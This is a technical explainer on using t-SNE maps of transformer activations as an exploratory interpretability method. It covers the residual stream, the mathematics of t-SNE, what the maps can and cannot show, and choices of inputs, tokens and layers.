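# t-SNE plots of transformer activations as an exploratory method in interpretability research

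## Activation space and the purpose of exploratory plots

A t-SNE plot of transformer activations is a two-dimensional map of vectors that a language model computes while it processes text. Each point stands for one vector, and vectors that are close together in the model should be close together on the map. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what neural networks compute, draw these maps to get a first idea of which properties of a text a model represents and at what stage of its computation. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) predates the transformer and works on any collection of vectors, not just activations.

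### From text to activations

A transformer language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a chunk of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole word but sometimes a fragment or a punctuation mark. *Understanding and Controlling the Activations of Language Models* (Jorgensen, 2023) uses the string "The sky is" as an example. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, splits this string into three tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table learned during training and adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position. At this point, the vector for "sky" contains no information about the words around it.

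The network then revises every vector in a series of blocks, 12 of them in the smallest GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. A block starts with an attention layer, which computes for each token a weighted mix of information from that token and the tokens before it. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one token to another. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither layer replaces the vector; each adds its output to it:

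$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP output}.$$

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last block, a matrix turns the residual stream at the final token into one score per vocabulary entry, and the scores become probabilities. Because the layers only add to the stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) can write the scores as a sum of one term for the original token vector and one for each component's addition.

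Each layer works on a copy of the residual stream normalised by LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and rescales the result to a standard length. Jorgensen shows that this puts every vector on the surface of a sphere, apart from learned adjustments that the following calculation can absorb. So two residual stream vectors that point the same way but differ in length give the next layer nearly the same input, even if they are far apart.

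An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one place in the network. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* records six activations per token in each block: the two normalised copies of the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after each of the two additions.

### Why the numbers are hard to read

The residual stream has 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 small, 1,600 in GPT-2 XL, and 12,288 in GPT-3. If we treat the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small as coordinates, each activation is a point in a 768-dimensional space, called activation space. All activations from the same place in the network share this space. Jorgensen avoids comparing activations directly across layers, since a property's representation may change from one layer to the next.

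A text of 100 tokens produces 7.68 million numbers in GPT-2 XL, counting only the residual stream after each of the 48 blocks. That is too many to read directly, but a bigger problem is that a single coordinate need not mean anything. Ferrando and colleagues explain why with a small linear network that multiplies its input by one matrix and then another. If the vectors between the two matrices are rotated and the second matrix is adjusted to undo the rotation, the output stays the same even though every intermediate coordinate has changed. The same is largely true of the residual stream, because layers take their inputs from it and add their outputs to it through matrices. Inside an MLP layer, however, a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which breaks the symmetry and makes a single neuron more likely to have a meaning of its own.

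Rotating the activation space preserves the distances and angles between activations. That is a good reason to ask which activations lie near each other rather than what coordinate 412 stands for. But 600 activations have 179,700 pairwise distances, too many to take in from a table. A map shows many of these relations at once, though it distorts some of them.

### What a point, a colour and a panel stand for

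In a typical plot, each point represents the activation at one token of one input text, at one place in the network. Researchers often use the last token because attention can bring in information from all the earlier tokens, and because the model makes its next prediction from that position. The point's colour shows a label that the researcher attached to the text, such as its language or the data set it came from. t-SNE places the points using only the activations, not the labels, which is why agreement between colour and position is interesting. Each panel shows one layer, and a row of panels shows the same texts from earlier to later layers.

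One of Jorgensen's figures has this form. Each point represents the residual stream of GPT-2 small at the last token of a short story. The colours mark the story's genre (sports, fantasy or science fiction), and the panels show layers 0, 5 and 12.

Other colour conventions exist, so a reader has to check which one applies. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, which uses two mapping methods other than t-SNE, puts activations from many layers on a single map. Blue marks attention layers, red marks MLP layers, and darker shades mark earlier layers. A separation between blue and red in such a figure is therefore a difference between the network's components, not between texts.

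### Exploration and confirmation

What one may conclude from such a plot depends on its purpose, and the terms for describing that purpose come from the statistician John Tukey. *Rememberances of Things EDA* (Friendly, 2022) traces the movement for exploratory data analysis to a paper Tukey published in 1962, when formal mathematical statistics dominated the field and many statisticians thought little of graphs. *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing* (Tukey, 1980) describes exploratory analysis as detective work. A good exploratory tool finds many clues, including some that are misleading and that further data will not support. In another 1980 article, partly reproduced in the blog post *Tukey quote I half-remembered*, Tukey calls the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated".

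In Tukey's stricter sense of the term, confirmatory analysis assesses the uncertainty of a finding on data that nobody has yet explored. The analyst decides what to compute beforehand, based on an earlier exploration of similar data, a theory, or a plan. Tukey uses "critical analysis" for any assessment of uncertainty, whether or not the data are fresh. Suppose a researcher sees two clusters on a t-SNE plot, then measures how well the two groups separate in the same activations and reports a high figure. The figure may be correct, but the researcher chose the question after seeing the data, so the analysis is critical and not yet confirmatory. To make it confirmatory, the researcher would need to repeat the measurement on activations from a new set of texts.

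An exploratory plot has to be quick enough to draw many times, under several colourings and at several layers. Each point also has to be traceable to its text, because an unexplained cluster is useful only to someone who can read what is in it. Jorgensen explored a reading comprehension task this way and found clusters that followed the name of a character the question had not asked about. A false lead does little harm at this stage, provided that someone follows it up. A plot used for confirmation needs its inputs, layer and settings fixed beforehand, along with a statement of what picture would count as failure. Such a statement is hard to write for t-SNE maps, because people judge them by eye. Most confirmation therefore relies on quantities computed in activation space, and researchers use the map to help choose which quantities to compute.

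Gelman (2025) disputes the division, arguing in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing* that graphs and significance tests are both ways of checking a model. This argument is useful for reading t-SNE maps, because a cluster is only surprising relative to some expectation of how the map would look if the property made no difference, and people who draw these maps seldom state that expectation. But it doesn't remove the problem of using the same data twice, which is the most important part of Tukey's distinction for activations.

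### Why nearness might mean anything

Researchers use this method in the hope that inputs the model treats alike have nearby activations. Jorgensen relies on this when treating clusters on a t-SNE map as a sign that different inputs have similar activations, and when using the clusters to judge which features the model represents and in which layer each first appears. A feature here is a property of the input that the model may represent, such as its language or genre.

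A reasonable argument for the hope is that the model computes everything after a given layer from the residual stream at that layer. If two texts have nearly identical activations at every token, the later layers will usually produce nearly identical outputs.

The argument is weaker in reverse, or when the vectors are only "nearer than most" rather than "nearly identical". Distance in activation space adds up every difference between two vectors, including differences that later layers ignore. Two stories might lie far apart because they end in different punctuation, while a small difference in another direction determines what the model writes next. A plot of final tokens also leaves out the earlier tokens, which later attention layers can still use. Nearness is therefore evidence of similar treatment, but its strength depends on how much of the distance comes from differences that affect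 the output.

### Clusters and directions

Many researchers hold a more specific view of how models represent features, which they call the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, defines it as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space. In symbols, an activation is roughly a sum

$$h \approx c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + c_3 v_3 + \dots,$$

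where each $v_i$ is a fixed vector belonging to one feature and $c_i$ is the strength of that feature in the text at hand.

The best-known illustration of the linear representation hypothesis predates the transformer. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) distinguishes this kind of evidence, where pairs of inputs that differ in one concept differ by a similar vector, from the evidence of probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off activations by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same under each. Someone who writes that a feature "is a direction" should ideally state which version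 they mean.

Jorgensen argues that attention encourages linear representations. If the attention weights are held fixed, each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer) is a linear map, so it does the same thing to every vector along a given direction, up to scale. Jorgensen concedes that the case for MLP layers is weaker and rests mainly on their having to share the residual stream with attention. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on training instead. They use a simplified mathematical model of how concepts give rise to text to show that next-token prediction, combined with the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to find, promotes linear representations. Some of the predictions also held in the language model LLaMA-2.

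A space of 1,600 dimensions can hold far more than 1,600 such directions if they only need to be nearly perpendicular. Jorgensen estimates that at least 3,000 vectors fit into it with a cosine similarity below 0.1 between any two (0 means perpendicular, 1 means the same direction), and around $10^{14}$ if the limit is 0.2. These are estimates about the geometry, not counts of features in an actual model, but they show how one activation could carry many features at once.

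The hypothesis is well supported for some features but probably false as a universal rule. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods that depend on it, accepts that not all representations are perfectly linear. Engels and colleagues studied features that need more than one dimension. Black and colleagues proposed that networks represent features by convex regions of activation space, in which case a feature's presence would depend on whether the activation falls inside the region.

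The presence or absence of clusters on a t-SNE map doesn't establish whether a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, because a direction can distinguish texts well while contributing little to the distances between them. In an artificial example with 768 dimensions, a feature shifts activations by 4 units along one direction, and everything else about the texts scatters them with a standard deviation of 1 unit along every axis. Someone who knows the direction can sort texts by the feature with about 98% accuracy. But two texts that share the feature are on average 39.2 units apart, and two that don't are 39.4 apart, with a spread of about 1 unit from pair to pair. t-SNE works from near neighbours, so it has very little information for separating the two groups, and their colours may come out mostly mixed. Real activations scatter much less evenly, so the numbers are only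 an illustration.

A t-SNE map can also show clean clusters for a property that no direction in activation space separates. For example, a model might represent the sentiment of reviews along one line, with hostile reviews at one end, lukewarm ones in the middle and enthusiastic ones at the other end. If we colour the points by whether the review is strongly worded, the map could show three distinct clusters, two in one colour and one in the other. No direction would separate the strongly worded reviews from the rest, because the lukewarm ones lie between the hostile and enthusiastic ones.

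A line between the centres of two compact clusters in activation space always gives a direction, but that direction reflects every average difference between the two groups of texts, not only the feature of interest. The hypothesis that features are directions also requires the same vector to correspond to the feature in other contexts, including texts that were not plotted. A t-SNE map doesn't show that vector, because t-SNE is not a linear projection and an arrow on the map matches no single direction in activation space. Two neat clusters would also be expected if the model represented features as convex regions. Jorgensen therefore grants that the plots and other measurements did not settle how GPT-2 represents the features, and argues for directions separately, from the success of linear probes and the structure of attention.

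## How t-SNE turns activations into a two-dimensional map

t-SNE takes a set of activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and gives each one a position $y_1, \dots, y_n$ on a flat map. It doesn't try to reproduce the distances between activations. It converts them into affinities, which are high for near neighbours and almost zero for most other pairs, and then moves the map points until the affinities computed from the map resemble those computed from the activations. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, developed the method from stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), which Hinton and Roweis had published in 2002.

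### From distances to affinities

For each activation $x_i$, the algorithm centres a Gaussian (a bell curve) of width $\sigma_i$ on it and computes an affinity to every other activation. If $D_{ij}$ is the squared distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$, the affinity of $x_i$ to $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}}, \qquad p_{i|i} = 0.$$

The value $p_{j|i}$ is the probability of picking $x_j$ as the neighbour of $x_i$ when we pick at random, in proportion to the height of the curve at each point.

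Suppose an activation has only three neighbours, at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the width is 1. The exponentials are $e^{-0.5} = 0.607$, $e^{-2} = 0.135$ and $e^{-4.5} = 0.011$. Dividing each by their sum, 0.753, gives affinities of about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The farthest neighbour is three times as far away as the nearest but has less than a fiftieth of the nearest one's affinity.

The researcher doesn't set the widths directly. Instead, the researcher chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm searches for the width that produces it at each activation. The definition is

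$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i},$$

where $H_i$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the affinity is spread. Equal affinity to $k$ neighbours gives a perplexity of exactly $k$, so perplexity is an effective number of neighbours. In the example, $H_i$ is 0.79 bits and the perplexity is about 1.7. A perplexity of 2 would need a width of about 1.16, which changes the affinities to 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out that entropy rises continuously with the width, so there is a single best width for each activation. A binary search finds it.

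t-SNE gives activations in dense regions narrow Gaussians and isolated ones wide Gaussians, so each activation has about the same effective number of neighbours, however far away those neighbours are. This removes most information about density before the algorithm places any points on the map.

The affinity of $x_i$ to $x_j$ usually differs from that of $x_j$ to $x_i$. A lone activation outside a dense group has members of the group as its nearest neighbours, while they have much nearer ones. t-SNE averages the two directions:

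$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

The division makes the affinities sum to 1 over all ordered pairs. Averaging ensures that each activation's affinities sum to at least $1/2n$, half of an equal share, so an outlier's position on the map still affects the cost. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered a more obvious way to get symmetric affinities, using one Gaussian width for all pairs, but an outlier would then have tiny affinities to everything and its position would hardly affect the cost.

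### Affinities on the map and the crowding problem

For the map points, t-SNE computes affinities from a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

t-SNE converts distances between map points into similarities using a curve shaped like Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method the "t" in its name. All map points share the same curve, and its width is fixed.

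SNE used a Gaussian on the map too, and its maps suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem, where a plane has too little room for moderately distant points. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far from one another, but in a plane only three can. Volume also grows much faster with radius in higher dimensions. If points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, 99.9% of them are more than half a radius from the centre, compared with 75% in a disc. A map that gets the short distances right therefore has to put moderately distant points much too far apart. SNE attracts each of these pairs only weakly, but there are so many that their combined attraction pulls the points into the middle of the map and closes the gaps between clusters.

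The t-distribution helps because it has a heavy tail, meaning it falls off slowly at long range. The table gives the map distance at which each curve, before normalisation, drops to a given fraction of its peak.

| Fraction of peak | Gaussian, $e^{-d^2}$ | t-distribution, $1/(1+d^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 | 100 |

Near neighbours end up about as close together as under a Gaussian, but pairs with low affinity can be many times farther apart without any mismatch. This removes the unwanted attraction and lets gaps open.

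Lee and Verleysen (2011), in *Shift-invariant similarities circumvent distance concentration in stochastic neighbor embedding and variants*, are less sure that crowding explains t-SNE's success. They say the heavy tail stretches distances and reinforces the separation between clusters, and they cite work in which NeRV, a related method without a heavy tail, performed as well as t-SNE. Under either explanation, some of the white space on a t-SNE map comes from the heavy-tailed curve rather than from the activations.

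### The cost and what it preserves

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of affinities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise:

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence that t-SNE minimises penalises separating near neighbours more heavily than placing distant points close together. Take three activations A, B and C, where B is a near neighbour of both A and C, but A and C are far apart. Suppose the pairs A–B, B–C and A–C have 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 of the total affinity. A map with the three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle places A and C too close together. It gives each pair a share of one third, and the divergence is 0.32. A map that separates C from its neighbour B might have shares of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, for a divergence of 1.24, almost four times as large.

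The reason is easier to see if we expand the logarithm. Because the $p_{ij}$ sum to 1,

$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log\left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right) + \log Z + \text{constant}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k \neq l} \left(1 + \|y_k - y_l\|^2\right)^{-1}.$$

The sum grows when activations with a high affinity move apart on the map. A pair with an affinity near zero adds almost nothing to the sum, wherever the two points are. Such a pair affects the sum only through $Z$, which has 359,400 terms for 600 activations, so misplacing one pair changes the sum very little.

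A t-SNE map preserves near neighbours better than anything else. Activations that are very close in activation space will usually be close on the map, but points that are close on the map don't always represent activations that are close in activation space. If two clusters have almost no affinity to each other, the cost function does little to determine how far apart they are or which other clusters they are next to.

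### Moving the points

The algorithm starts with all the map points in a tiny random cloud and improves their positions by gradient descent. At each step it computes the direction in which the cost rises fastest and moves the points the other way. Van der Maaten and Hinton derive the gradient for one point:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4 \sum_j (p_{ij} - q_{ij}) \left(1 + \|y_i - y_j\|^2\right)^{-1} (y_i - y_j).$$

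They compare this to a set of springs between the points. If $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, the two points are too far apart and the spring pulls them together; if it is smaller, the spring pushes them apart. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, split the same expression in two:

$$\frac{1}{4}\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} q_{ij} Z (y_i - y_j)}_{\text{attraction}} - \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} q_{ij}^2 Z (y_i - y_j)}_{\text{repulsion}}.$$

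Attraction depends on the activations through $p_{ij}$, while repulsion acts between all map points and depends only on their positions in the map. At a large map distance $d$, attraction falls off like $1/d$ and repulsion like $1/d^3$. So if a cluster splits early in the run, attraction can still pull its two halves back together. In SNE, this required adding carefully tuned random noise.

The original runs took 1,000 steps and used momentum, so each step also continued part of the previous one. The descent ends in a local minimum, and a different random start can lead to a different map. Van der Maaten and Hinton count this as a major weakness, although the quality of their maps varied little from run to run.

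Early exaggeration also has a large effect on the result. During the first steps, the algorithm multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant. The original paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and van der Maaten's 2014 version used a factor of 12 for 250 steps. The $q_{ij}$ still sum to 1, so they can't match the inflated values, and attraction dominates. Natural clusters contract into tight clumps, and the empty space between them makes it easier for whole clumps to move past one another into a better arrangement. In an experiment on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, Linderman and Steinerberger used a much larger factor, about a tenth of the number of points. With this factor, early exaggeration did essentially all of the clustering, and the remaining steps rearranged the clusters.

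### Changes to the activations that the map cannot show

t-SNE uses the activations only to compute the affinities $p_{ij}$. Any change to the activations that does not alter the affinities therefore produces the same map, given the same starting positions. With Euclidean distance, three such changes matter for reading a plot.

Adding the same vector $v$ to every activation doesn't change the distances between them, because $(x_i + v) - (x_j + v) = x_i - x_j$. A t-SNE map depends only on these distances, so it can't show a component that all the plotted activations share, however important that component is to the model. For example, if a researcher added a steering vector (a vector meant to change the model's output) to every activation, a map of the altered activations would look the same as a map of the originals. The difference could appear only if both sets were plotted on one map.

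Multiplying every activation by the same number $c$ has no effect on the map. All squared distances change by a factor of $c^2$, but the search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity then returns $c\sigma_i$ instead of $\sigma_i$, and the factor cancels. If the activations at one layer were ten times as long as at another but otherwise identical, their maps would match.

The least intuitive case is a constant $K$ added to all squared distances between different activations. The affinities then become

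$$\frac{e^{-(D_{ij} + K)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(D_{ik} + K)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-K/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-D_{ij}/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-K/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-D_{ik}/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}.$$

In the earlier example, adding 100 to each of the squared distances 1, 4 and 9 gives 101, 104 and 109. At a width of 1, the affinities are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, and the perplexity is 1.7. But the distances are now 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44, so the farthest neighbour is only 4% farther away than the nearest, instead of three times as far.

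Giving each activation an extra coordinate, equal to $\sqrt{K/2}$ for that activation and 0 for all the others, produces such a constant. Random variation along many axes has nearly the same effect. For Gaussian noise in $M$ dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances is $\sqrt{2/M}$ times their mean, which is 100% in two dimensions but only 5% in 768. Lee and Verleysen argue that methods that try to preserve distances do badly because no arrangement in a plane has distances that are all so similar. t-SNE avoids this problem because the shared constant cancels, leaving only the differences. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew, but the map hardly changed. As a result, the map can't show how large the separation is relative to the distances themselves, and Bergam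 and colleagues use this to prove that weak clusters can look strong.

Lee and Verleysen warn that near-duplicates can spoil this cancellation. At a perplexity of 2, the activation's neighbours at squared distances 101, 104 and 109 have affinities of 0.73, 0.24 and 0.04. If the activation also has an almost exact copy at distance 0, the copy has an affinity of 0.81 and the other three have 0.07, 0.06 and 0.06. The width must grow so much to reach beyond the copy that the differences among the other three almost disappear.

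Bergam and colleagues found that the constant also fails to cancel exactly if the researcher first reduces the activations with PCA (principal component analysis, a linear projection onto the directions of greatest variance). This is probably because PCA discards some of the variation that produces the constant. Shifting all the activations by the same amount or rescaling them together still has no effect.

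Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activations, ignores length, so we could multiply each activation by a different positive number without changing the map. This is a reason to use it on the residual stream, where LayerNorm removes most of the information about length anyway. Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance can change when we add the same vector to every activation, because angles depend on where the origin is. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if we add (10, 10) to both, the angle between them shrinks to about 5 degrees. A constant still cancels if we add it to the quantity in the exponent, which may be the cosine distance or its square, depending on the software. But extra coordinates that add a constant to the squared Euclidean distances can change the map, because they alter the angles unevenly when activations differ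 in length.

### Evidence that real clusters appear

Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, and the map separated the ten digits almost perfectly. They also made a map with a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 images in the dataset. A classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13% on this map, compared with 5.75% on the original pixels, so the map had kept the neighbourhoods needed to tell digits apart. On photographs of 40 people, t-SNE split some people's ten pictures into two clusters, usually because the head was turned or the expression was different. The clusters reflected pixel distances between images, which didn't always match the labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest running t-SNE on a neural network's internal representation instead of on raw data, as interpretability researchers now do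 with activations.

Shaham and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stochastic Neighbor Embedding separates well-separated clusters*, proved that the best possible SNE map separates clusters that are well separated in the input. However, gradient descent may never reach that map. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, add that the 2017 proof is only informative if there are many more clusters than points per cluster, which is unrealistic.

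Linderman and Steinerberger analysed the descent itself. They proved that during early exaggeration, each cluster shrinks exponentially fast to a small ball on the map, under three assumptions:

- Any two activations in the same cluster have an affinity $p_{ij}$ of at least $1/(10nm)$, where $m$ is the size of the cluster.
- For each activation, the product of the exaggeration factor, the step size and its total affinity to its own cluster is between 1/100 and 9/10.
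- All map points start within 0.01 of the origin along each axis.

The size of the ball depends on the activations' affinities to other clusters. If these sum to more than a small fraction of $1/n$ per activation, the theorem gives no useful bound. The theorem also assumes a limit on the step size. An activation's affinities to its own cluster sum to roughly $1/n$, so the exaggeration factor times the step size has to be below about $0.9n$. The common values of 12 and 200 give a product of 2,400, which is low enough only if there are about 2,700 activations or more, so the theorem doesn't cover a map of a few hundred activations made with those values.

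Even when the theorem applies, two clusters could in principle shrink to the same place, though Linderman and Steinerberger consider this extremely unlikely with a random start. Arora and colleagues closed this gap. They call a map a full visualisation if every point is at most half as far from any point in its own cluster as from any point outside it. Their theorem guarantees such a map, with a probability of at least 0.99 over the random start, if the clusters are round and well separated in the following sense:

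- Within a cluster, distances are nearly equal. There is a typical squared distance $b$ such that no pair is closer than $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each activation has at least 51% of its cluster within $b$. The number $\gamma$ sets how much variation is allowed.
- The squared distance between activations in different clusters is at least $1 + \gamma \log n$ times the larger of the two clusters' $b$.
- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average size, and the number of clusters $k$ is far below $n^{1/5}$.
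- The widths follow a set formula, and the exaggeration factor is far above $k^2\sqrt{n}\log n$ and far below $n$.

The proof tracks the centre of each cluster on the map. The random start puts the centres a small distance apart, and during exaggeration they move so slowly that the clusters shrink to tiny balls before any two can merge.

For round Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, the theorem requires the centres to be about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is much less than the radius of the clusters, which is about $d^{1/2}$. In 768 dimensions, the separation is about 5.3 and the radius is about 27.7. A random linear projection to two dimensions would need a separation on the scale of the radius.

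Squared distances within a cluster average $2d$, with a random spread on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. A separation of $\Delta$ adds $\Delta^2$ to the squared distances between clusters. Because the $2d$ cancels, $\Delta^2$ only has to exceed the spread, which happens when $\Delta$ is greater than roughly $d^{1/4}$. In the earlier artificial example, the feature's shift of 4 units added only 16 to squared distances that varied by about 78 from pair to pair, which is why t-SNE might fail to separate the two groups.

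These theorems make it reasonable to expect strong, compact clusters of activations to appear on a map, but they rarely apply to an actual plot. With 600 activations in two clusters, the theorem of Arora and colleagues would require an exaggeration factor far above 627 and far below 600, which is impossible. With larger sets, it requires factors far above the usual 12. It also covers the map only at the end of early exaggeration, before the remaining steps. Real data may not have such round and distinct clusters. Bergam and colleagues cite *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) for well-clustered real data sets that fail the separation condition and whose clusters t-SNE did not show faithfully, even after reasonable tuning. The theorems also don't guarantee that clusters on the map correspond to clusters in the input.

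## Choosing inputs, layers and positions, and preparing the activations

A t-SNE map shows whichever differences dominate the distances between activations, whether or not they interest the researcher. Jorgensen writes several sets of texts of equal size, runs the model on them, stores one activation per text from a chosen place in the network, and gives all the stored activations to t-SNE together. Each step can create or hide clusters.

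### Natural text or templates

A template is a fixed string with slots to fill in. It lets the researcher change one thing and keep the rest the same, which leaves few possible explanations for a cluster. But a result may hold only for that template.

Natural text is more varied, but its properties tend to vary together. Sports stories and fantasy stories differ in names, punctuation and sentence length as well as genre. Length alone can have a large effect. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) compares activations for code in several programming languages with activations for English. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between a programming language's similarity to English and the average length of its code samples was as strong as 0.96.

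There are compromises between the two. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used 1,012 sentences that translators had put into ten languages, so the content was the same in every language. A researcher can also add the same closing phrase to every natural text, so that they all end in the same token.

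### Tokenisation

Two strings that look alike can produce different tokens. Jorgensen warns that GPT-2's tokeniser treats "x + y =" and "x + y = " differently. The trailing space means that the second string's final token is no longer the equals sign. If only one group of inputs has the trailing space, the groups are already separate before the model computes anything.

Inputs with different numbers of tokens cause a similar problem. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* explains that each of GPT-2's 1,024 possible positions has its own vector, so the activations for an equals sign at position 4 and one at position 7 differ even before the first layer. Llama models instead encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention layers, so a difference in length first shows up in the activations after the first attention layer.

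It is safest to print and count the tokens of a few inputs from each group. When software pads short texts to a common length, the researcher also has to pick out the last token that isn't padding.

### A design with identical starting points

Jorgensen compared strings of the form "x + y =" with "x * y =", where x and y run from 0 to 24, giving 25 × 25 = 625 strings of each kind. Each string has five tokens: GPT-2's end-of-text marker (which we'll assume comes first), the first number, the operator, the second number, and the equals sign. The equals sign is then always at position 4, counting from 0.

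Before the first layer, the activation at the final token is

$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{vector for "="} + \text{vector for position 4}.$$

The input at the final position is the same for all 1,250 strings. Only attention moves information between tokens, so the activations there can differ only if attention brings in information from the numbers and the operator. An MLP layer can then enlarge or reshape the difference, but any separation on a map of a later layer must have started with attention.

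The design also includes every pair of numbers once with each operator, so the numbers alone can't separate addition from multiplication. But the two groups contain different symbols, and attention may simply have copied the "+" or "*" into the final position. Adding strings such as "x plus y =" would help test this, provided the tokeniser keeps "plus" as one token. If these strings join the "+" cluster, the grouping follows the operation and not just the symbol.

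Control groups need the same check. Jorgensen made one by replacing the integers with random tokens, which keeps the equals sign at the end. Another control consisted of addition strings with their characters shuffled. These can end in a digit or a plus sign, so some of their activations differ from the rest before the first layer.

### What t-SNE does with duplicates

To check that the starting points are identical, the researcher should subtract the activations rather than draw a map. If all 1,250 activations are the same, every distance is zero and each activation has an affinity of 1/1,249 to every other, whatever the width of the Gaussian. The perplexity is then always 1,249, so a search for a width that gives a perplexity of 30 can't succeed. The t-SNE loss reaches its minimum, zero, when all the map points coincide. In practice the run may stop with a tiny cloud left over from the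 random initialization, which plotting software then enlarges to fill the figure. Rounding errors in the distances can also add a pattern, because t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the distances.

Smaller sets of duplicates also cause problems. Suppose 41 activations are exact copies and the perplexity is set to 30. Each copy has 40 neighbours at distance zero, so its perplexity can't fall below 40. The search for a Gaussian width that gives a perplexity of 30 shrinks the width as far as it can, and the copies lose their affinity to everything else. They form a tight clump on the map, and only the other activations' affinities to the copies connect the clump to the rest. Unless the number of copies is of interest, keeping one copy of each duplicated activation and recording how many there were is better.

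### Which token, layer and component

The last token's activation is useful for studying what the model is about to do, but it includes information from earlier tokens only if attention has already moved it there. An average over all tokens also includes information still held at other positions, and it depends less on how the text ends. However, it mixes the words that matter with many that don't, and it loses their order.

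For a first look, plotting several evenly spaced layers is better than plotting one. Early layers are useful for checking the inputs, because differences between the tokens themselves are still easy to see. For properties of the whole text, the middle layers are a reasonable place to start. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found that the similarity between activations for related tasks in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct rose to a plateau in the middle layers and declined in the final ones. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that the overall similarity between activations in Llama models jumped at the second layer, was fairly stable in the middle, and rose again towards the end. If the plots change between layers near either end of the network, the cause may therefore be a general change in geometry rather than the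 property under study.

The choice of component depends on the question:

- The residual stream contains everything that earlier layers have added, so it suits questions about what information is available at a given layer.
- The attention output contains only what one attention layer has just brought in from the text so far, and can help to find the layer where a difference enters.
- The MLP output contains what one MLP layer has computed from a single token's vector.

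A cluster in one layer's output may not persist in later layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports cases where adjacent layers of a Llama model made partly opposing additions to the residual stream, with cosine similarities mostly between −0.15 and −0.25. Researchers can also plot the query and key vectors that attention uses to compute its weights, but these vectors need their own adjustments.

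### The narrow cone

If activations pointed in all directions equally, two random ones would have a cosine similarity of about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an average of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2 small, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh describes the activations as lying in a narrow cone. This unevenness is usually called anisotropy.

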